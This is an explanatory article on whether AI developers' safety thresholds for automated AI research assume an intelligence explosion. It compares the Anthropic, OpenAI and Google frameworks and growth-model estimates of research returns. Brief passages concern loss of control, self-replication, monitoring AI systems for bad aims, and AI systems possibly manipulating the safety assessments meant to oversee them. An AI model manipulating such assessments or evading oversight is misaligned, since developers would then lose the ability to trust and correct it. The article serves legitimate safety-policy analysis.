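# Do safety thresholds for automated AI research presuppose an intelligence explosion?

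## Safety frameworks, AI research and the idea of an intelligence explosion

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities of its models would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Most frameworks cover help with weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Several, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also treat the automation of AI research as a danger. Critics say this makes sense only if one accepts the intelligence explosion, a contested theory in which AI improves its own software in a runaway loop without needing more computing power. Defenders reply that a threshold for automated AI research is a warning sign worth having however fast AI progresses.

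### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, using an idea from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined them later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve used capability thresholds. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. OpenAI (2026) has since published a companion document that matches its practices to the new laws in California and the EU, while keeping its original framework as the foundation.

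A capability threshold is the "if" part of a commitment that if a model can do a certain thing, its developer will take certain precautions. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor store its weights.

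Nobody can run the decisive test, which would mean asking amateurs to build the weapon, so developers give the model easier tasks, such as answering expert questions in biology. A model that does badly on those is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that does well might still be harmless in practice. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when the tests show that the threshold is near.

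Part of the appeal of a safety threshold is that people can agree to it even if they disagree about when, or whether, the dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than a programme of tests.

The "then" half has loosened over time. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to commit to the industry-wide list on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with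 the weakest protections set the pace.

Thresholds still change what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the top hacking threshold in its framework, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure computing environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and extra work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI thus applied the restriction on preliminary evidence, and much of the research moved to other models instead of stopping.

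### Direct and indirect harms

The purpose of a threshold for weapons or hacking is easy to see. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only a few steps separate the top biological threshold from such harm. A model helps an expert create a new pathogen, somebody releases it, and millions may die. A model at the top hacking threshold could be used to attack military or industrial systems.

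In its entry on AI research, OpenAI worries that new capabilities, and new risks with them, might appear faster than the company's oversight could find and deal with them, and that people might lose control of the AI system itself. The entry doesn't describe anyone being harmed. For people to die, there would have to be at least one more step, in which the faster research produces a model that is dangerous for some other reason.

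Other developers also describe the danger indirectly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls skill at AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could make misuse worse and make AI systems harder to control. Anthropic worries that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Amazon mentions the faster arrival of models that help with weapons and hacking in its threshold.

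Not every company thinks an indirect danger needs its own threshold. Six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared list automated AI research among the threats they cover. Meta's framework does not list it, and instead treats it as an "enabling" capability that Meta considers when judging how much a model could help with weapons or hacking.

AI research can also be a threshold for a reason that has little to do with runaway loops. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, included it among six candidate thresholds partly as a stand-in for other fields, because an AI system that could do research by itself might be dangerous in many of them, and watching one is simpler than watching all. Anthropic makes a similar choice. Its threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or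 weapons, but for now the company tests only for AI research, because current systems are likely to be strong there and the ability is easier to assess.

### What AI research consists of

The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coming up with hypotheses was a small part of that work, and implementing them took longer.

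Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later drew up a fuller list. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in them, but its descriptions are too broad to show which parts of an AI researcher's job a model can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks.

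A team that wants to make training cheaper must first decide whether the project deserves people and chips, and later whether to continue it. The team designs the change, writes the engineering specification, and builds the code and datasets. In the run phase, it starts the training and evaluation runs, monitors them for faults and keeps large clusters of hardware working. For a finished model, this phase also includes serving it reliably to users. The team then analyzes the results, along with relevant work from outside the company. Finally, it communicates its findings, feedback and decisions to others.

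Epoch's researchers rated each task on the list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. They describe the ratings as quite subjective. They also say that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. For instance, people write memos to pass on what they have learned, but AI systems may have other ways of doing this. If so, a company could automate its research without automating every task on the list.

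The phases depend on one another, and OpenAI warns that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop. It also warns that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more and more of researchers' effort as AI takes over the rest. A step that holds back the whole process in this way is called a bottleneck. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion concerns which bottlenecks would remain once AI could do most of the work.

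The main inputs to AI research are labour (the researchers and engineers), compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs the models) and data (the material the models learn from). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "algorithmic advances" in place of labour. But those advances are a product of research, so for a question about automating research it makes more sense to count the people who do it.

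Automation would change the labour input first. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought guesses that the top researchers behind today's biggest innovations number only in the "double digits". A company with AI systems at that level could run thousands or millions of copies. But the copies and their experiments would need chips, so the company's research labour would draw on the same stock of compute that it needs for training new models.

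### More compute and better software

AI developers make progress by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute they have, which is software progress. Compute grows as companies spend more on chips and as each dollar buys more computing power. Software improves when, for example, someone finds a more efficient way to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold each year. At that rate, training a model of the same ability would take 9,000 chips this year, 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after.

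*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an estimate, drawn from hundreds of past language models, that compute grew ten-million-fold in ten years and better algorithms added a further factor of more than ten thousand. The two factors multiply. In an example from Anthropic's policy, tripling both compute and efficiency makes the effective scale of training nine times larger.

Automated researchers could speed up improvements in software much sooner than growth in compute, which is what matters for the dispute over AI research thresholds. More compute requires more chips, which have to be manufactured and installed in data centres with enough electricity. A better training method can go straight into the next training run, and finding one is mostly intellectual work, which AI may learn to do fairly early. Better software would then give better AI researchers, who could improve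 the software again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this a software feedback loop and gives roughly even odds that it would make progress accelerate.

All of this assumes that software progress can continue without more compute, which may be only partly true. Researchers measure software progress by how much more a model can do with the same training compute. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that this gain is equally large for small and large training runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that improvements that help equally at every scale made up only a minor share of the total. Much of the rest may need ever more compute to be useful. If that holds in general, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from better software than the historical record suggests. The evidence comes from pre-training,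 the first stage of building a language model, so it is a weaker guide to the gains developers make later, when they refine a model or teach it to use tools.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than safety frameworks. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". Those would design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so caution was not its main aim. These steps don't specify how long each round of design would take, or how many chips and experiments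 it would need, and sceptics focus on this gap. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating for long enough to leave people orders of magnitude behind. He argues that Good's successors have not given good enough reasons to expect it.

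## How developers define their AI research thresholds

I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, but he didn't explain how to tell when one was close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each had to choose signs they can look for inside their own companies. Some of their thresholds measure how much AI helps human researchers. Others depend on whether AI could do the research without them, or on how fast AI is improving.

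Anthropic's policy is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Google's framework is in version 3.1, from April 2026, and Google applied it that October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model. OpenAI's framework is in version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds.

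| Threshold | What it measures | What has to happen | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Automation | OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Acceleration | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt |
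| Anthropic, first route | Automation | Models could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost | Security, monitoring and alignment work, with delay in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic, second route | Acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further | The same as for the first route |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety case |
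| Google, automation level 1 | Automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety case |

### Help, automation and acceleration

OpenAI's High level is the only threshold in the table defined by the help a model gives researchers. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. People can still choose every project at this level. The company's progress may not be any faster either, for example if the assistants write code quickly but the experiments then wait for chips.

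The automation thresholds are much more demanding. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Google's would have to be able to do the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, for roughly what the people cost. OpenAI's threshold is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" and sets no limit on cost, so a brilliant agent might qualify even if it was too expensive to run in large numbers. Any of these companies could reach its threshold without replacing anyone, because the test is whether AI could do the work.

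A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's top level, if it meets either of two indicators. The superhuman agent is the leading indicator, a sign that appears before research speeds up. The lagging indicator appears only once the acceleration is under way. To meet it, a model must bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks.

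Anthropic attaches more conditions to acceleration. It must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall. It compares that rate with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

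The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act before the doubling appears in its data. Anthropic has already relied on them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic cites expected future models and its overall rate of progress as the basis for determining that it has met the threshold.

The two baselines give different answers if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the easy ideas have run out, so that the field would move at half its old speed without AI, and AI tools bring it back to the old speed. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not meet its threshold, even though half the progress depends on AI. It reasoned that if other causes of slowdown keep cancelling out the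 help from AI, progress will most likely continue at the same pace.

### What a doubled rate of progress would take

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and software each triple in a normal year, which gives the ninefold increase mentioned earlier. Because the gains multiply, a year at double the rate has to bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

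Automated researchers would mostly be improving software. If compute still only triples during the year, software has to supply the rest:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

For AI development as a whole to go twice as fast, software progress, the part that automation affects most directly, would have to go three times as fast. Software normally triples in a year, and it would have to make three years of that progress in one.

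The exact figure depends on how much of normal progress comes from software. Call that share *f*, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then speeding up progress as a whole by a factor *s* means speeding up software by

1 + (*s* − 1) ÷ *f*

In Anthropic's example, software and compute contribute equally, so *f* is one half, and software would have to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. In the previous section's ten-year estimate, compute grew ten-million-fold and better algorithms added a factor of ten thousand, so *f* is 4/11 and software would have to improve 3.75 times as fast.

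The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled productivity. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive and software progress doubles as a result. This assumption is generous, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the output. Software then improves ninefold in a year while compute triples, for a total gain of 27 times. That gain would normally take a year and a half, so AI progress as a whole has sped up by only 50%.

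OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is much higher. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, five years of progress in one would multiply effective compute by 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000. With compute still tripling, software would have to improve about 20,000-fold, which is nine years of ordinary software progress in one. OpenAI requires the pace to last only several months, but even three months would bring more than two years of ordinary software progress. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts generations of models and measures against 2024, and neither company's definition is literally about effective compute. Even so, if automation tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer could be well past Anthropic's threshold for acceleration and well short of OpenAI's.

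### The reasons developers give

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the term recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, but they use it slightly differently. OpenAI treats it as another name for fully automated AI research. Anthropic, in its notes on the July 2026 revision, wrote that its threshold "is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but that this had proved difficult to turn into a workable test. Anthropic is therefore looking partly for acceleration, and automation that left the pace of progress unchanged would interest it less unless it covered the work of the entire research staff.

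Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons when it introduced the threshold in October 2024. It said that models that could significantly advance AI development might bring rapid and unpredictable progress, faster than it could evaluate the new risks. Such models might also be an early warning that AI would soon be able to automate research in other fields. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls the current version Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

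OpenAI has five general criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company gave self-improvement its own category because it saw the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose harmful effects might be hard to predict. But that unpredictability may make it hard to meet the "plausible" criterion, which requires OpenAI to identify a causal pathway to severe harm.

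OpenAI regards its lower threshold, High, as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. High is meant to leave enough time to prepare for the higher threshold, Critical, which requires large investments in safety research and security. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on both by the time a model reaches High.

Google's reasons have more to do with who gets hold of the model. Anyone who stole a model at these levels might be less careful than Google, and could use it to develop more powerful models with further dangerous capabilities, including ones the stolen model lacks.

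### What each company does at its threshold

OpenAI has the most drastic stated response. At Critical, it would "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of its framework, published in 2025, doesn't contain that standard. At the time, OpenAI had no models at that level and expected to update the framework again before it did. The length of a halt would therefore depend partly on how quickly OpenAI could specify the safeguards and controls.

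The framework has the same instruction for hacking, and OpenAI has since had to apply it there. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first model it had given that designation. It then set out the stronger safeguards Astra would need for release. Reaching Critical didn't end the project, and the framework also gives no reason to expect a permanent stop if a model reaches Critical for AI research.

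At the High level, the only safeguard that OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is tighter security. For hacking at the same level, it also lists safeguards against misuse and, if it uses a model widely within the company, safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model has aims its developers didn't intend. But OpenAI elsewhere proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category, including self-improvement.

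OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It also plans to test its models regularly for bad aims and to produce risk reports with at least one independent outside reviewer.

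Some of this was under way before November's filing. Anthropic (2026) recorded in April, in its notes on changes to the policy, that it had launched the security research projects. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks that goal as complete in October, after a comparison that used the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Part of the response to the threshold therefore consists of things that Anthropic had already decided to do.

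Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive or a team backed by a leading state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic notes that, by this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment and may be able to manipulate it. Developers making the second argument would therefore have to consider that much of their key evidence might be suspect.

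The threshold also matters for two of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model that crosses the threshold counts as one. Under the first promise, Anthropic would delay development and deployment as needed if it had such a model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, could make a strong argument for safety, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

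The most likely situation may be that several companies are close together and one of them is careless, in which case neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it has shown some willingness to hold back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such decisions still depend a good deal on the company's judgement. GovAI considers Anthropic's public plans and risk reports valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

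Google concentrates on security and on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. For security, it uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and recommends level 3 when AI has accelerated research and level 4 when AI can automate it. Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 to the industry. The requirement for a safety case can apply to large-scale use inside the company as well as to public release. This matters here because a developer could automate its own research with a model it never released.

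### How the wording has changed

The developers' early documents grouped AI research with other kinds of autonomy. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy" that covered both AI research and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI warned in the framework that a model able to do AI research entirely by itself could set off an intelligence explosion, which it described as runaway self-improvement.

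Version 2 split that category in April 2025. OpenAI made self-improvement one of its three main concerns and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of topics for further research. It explained that self-improvement was tested differently from the other two, and that it had not yet worked out well enough how those two could cause harm. The warning attached to Critical is now about "a major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D" that could outpace the company's oversight.

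Anthropic also began with self-replication, setting a threshold in its 2023 policy for models that could copy themselves and adapt. In an October 2024 revision, the company reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt more tests, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't justify the stronger safeguards. It added the AI research threshold in the same revision.

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its new AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth in effective compute. At the lower level, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from models with bad aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic still described the policy as a whole as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically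 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

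Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Anthropic now described the acceleration that worried it as two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, compressed into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first reading. The arithmetic above suggests that this is the stricter one. Under it, reports of much more productive staff are not enough to show that the company has reached the threshold.

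The current policy has no separate level for entry-level research. Its test for automation now covers Anthropic's entire research staff, so a model that can do a junior researcher's job could still be far from meeting it. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses. OpenAI already has a similar threshold, called High.

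### Developers without an AI research threshold

Amazon sets a threshold at full automation of AI research, and Microsoft includes AI research in a broader category for autonomous work. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had no threshold specifically for AI research. The comparison didn't include any leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. At a company without such a threshold, a model could become able to replace the entire research staff without triggering any published commitment, unless it also crossed a threshold for another risk, such as weapons or hacking.

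## What separates faster research from an intelligence explosion

If a company's models could replace its whole research staff, the company would have reached the automation thresholds of Anthropic and Google. It would not necessarily be heading for an intelligence explosion. People who argue about the subject may have any of five claims in mind, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
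2. AI can do all of the research, for about what people would cost.
3. When AI takes over the research, progress jumps to a faster pace.
4. After the jump, progress goes on getting faster, even with no new chips.
5. Progress gets faster so steeply that, on paper, it becomes infinite on a particular date.

The term "software intelligence explosion" usually means acceleration on a fixed stock of chips that lasts long enough to bring a very large gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls acceleration without new inputs "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time (a vertical asymptote on a graph).

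### Why one claim does not lead to the next

AI can speed up research without being able to take it over. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports that several AI researchers said an early coding assistant had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. People still had to decide what to program and how to interpret the results.

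Full automation may not speed up research either. If a company replaces each researcher with one AI system that is equally good, equally fast and equally expensive, it does the same amount of research as before. The first systems that can do all the work may also need a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But they expect the cost of running such systems to fall soon afterwards, and AI would then supply far more research labour than people do now.

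Whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary stock of chips that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need three papers and then four and a half, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

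Better AI leads to more AI researchers in both faster research and an intelligence explosion. The difference is whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some other input limits the feedback loop.

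Progress can keep accelerating forever without ever becoming infinite. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that, and so on. Capability would become enormous, but it would still be finite on any date, so rising growth rates are not a sign of a vertical asymptote.

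### The growth model

Most estimates of whether progress would accelerate use a formula from the economist Charles Jones, who developed it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Write *A* for the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and *I* for research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 50% instead of 100%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, growth from the same research effort slows by about 30% each time software doubles.

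While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, each doubling of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *I* gives:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research. This is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

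Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β − λ). The table shows this for two cases. In both, software doubled every eight months before automation, and automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes one month.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
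| Doubling time after ten doublings | half a month | two months |
| Doublings in the first year | about 23 | about 9 |
| If nothing else intervenes | infinite after about 15 months | back to the old pace after about eight years |

With *r* at 0.8 there is no intelligence explosion, because progress starts to slow right after the jump. But nine doublings that used to take six years now take one. If software normally supplies half of all AI progress and compute keeps growing as usual, overall AI progress would be about three and a half times as fast as before. That is more than the doubling in Anthropic's acceleration threshold but less than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. However, Anthropic also requires a trend that looks likely to bring further acceleration, which this case would no longer show after the jump.

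The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if λ is 1, but only 3% less if λ is 0.3. Two forecasters could therefore agree on *r* and still disagree about whether people would have time to react.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for five kinds of software, and much of the later work draws on it.

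| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming, an optimisation method | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | (standard error 0.15) |

The data behind most of these figures are thin. For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had a single number for progress, the average time efficiency took to double, measured over a period of four to 21 years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, so a student with one paper counts as much as a researcher with a career of breakthroughs. They warn that the results are sensitive to this choice, and that they had too little data to test whether the formula fits.

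The data for chess were much better, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Chess also had the lowest of the five estimates. A simpler method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, would have put *r* for chess at about 2.4, nearly three times too high.

Eth and Davidson start from these figures and give most weight to computer vision, the field they think is closest to today's leading AI. For algorithms in general, they also estimate a value of about 4 by dividing a typical 28% annual gain in efficiency by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. The same simple method failed for chess, and they advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt". They then allow for gains that the vision figures leave out, such as models becoming more capable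 as well as more efficient. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4.

Those figures come from a period when compute was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion would have to occur without that growth. More chips allowed more experiments and made new kinds of algorithm worth inventing. The second effect fits the evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* described earlier. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the growth in compute. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it, but their range also allows for no explosion.

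In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the same evidence to reach a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start with 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training methods also produce more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software matures.

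The answer depends heavily on judgements made along the way. Without the doubling for more capable models, the remaining steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate for efficiency alone is between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and falling returns.

They also estimate the initial speed-up. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times as fast. That makes 900 times as much research labour, yet they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Researchers working in parallel duplicate effort, experiments still need compute, and earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements. One source for this range was a survey of just five researchers, who guessed that overall AI progress would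 become 2 to 20 times faster.

Finally, they have to guess how much better software can get before it reaches a limit. They compare the training of an AI system with human learning, list ways human learning could be more efficient, and conclude that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient. In their simulations, *r* falls as software approaches the limit, so any explosion eventually slows down. With their median values, it starts to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

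Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of AI progress here counts gains from software and compute together, but software alone has to produce them, so three years equal six years of software progress. The slowing case in the table above produces that much in its first year. Fitting more than three years of progress into one therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, in the sense of progress that keeps accelerating. It can happen while the pace is falling if the initial jump in speed is near the top of the range. If the jump only doubles the speed of software progress, three years may not fit into one even while the pace is rising.

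Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether one number can describe the software at all. In the standard model, enough weak researchers are as good as one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does with each unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If only efficiency improves, ever more AI researchers end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

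An explosion in Tadepalli's model requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, and it happens 85% of the time in the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and this requirement could prevent an explosion even if both returns are above 1.

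In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. Full automation may therefore be unnecessary for an intelligence explosion, as well as insufficient.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with an index that combines scores on many tests, and calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. By this calculation, AI is speeding up research but not yet causing self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point has been rising.

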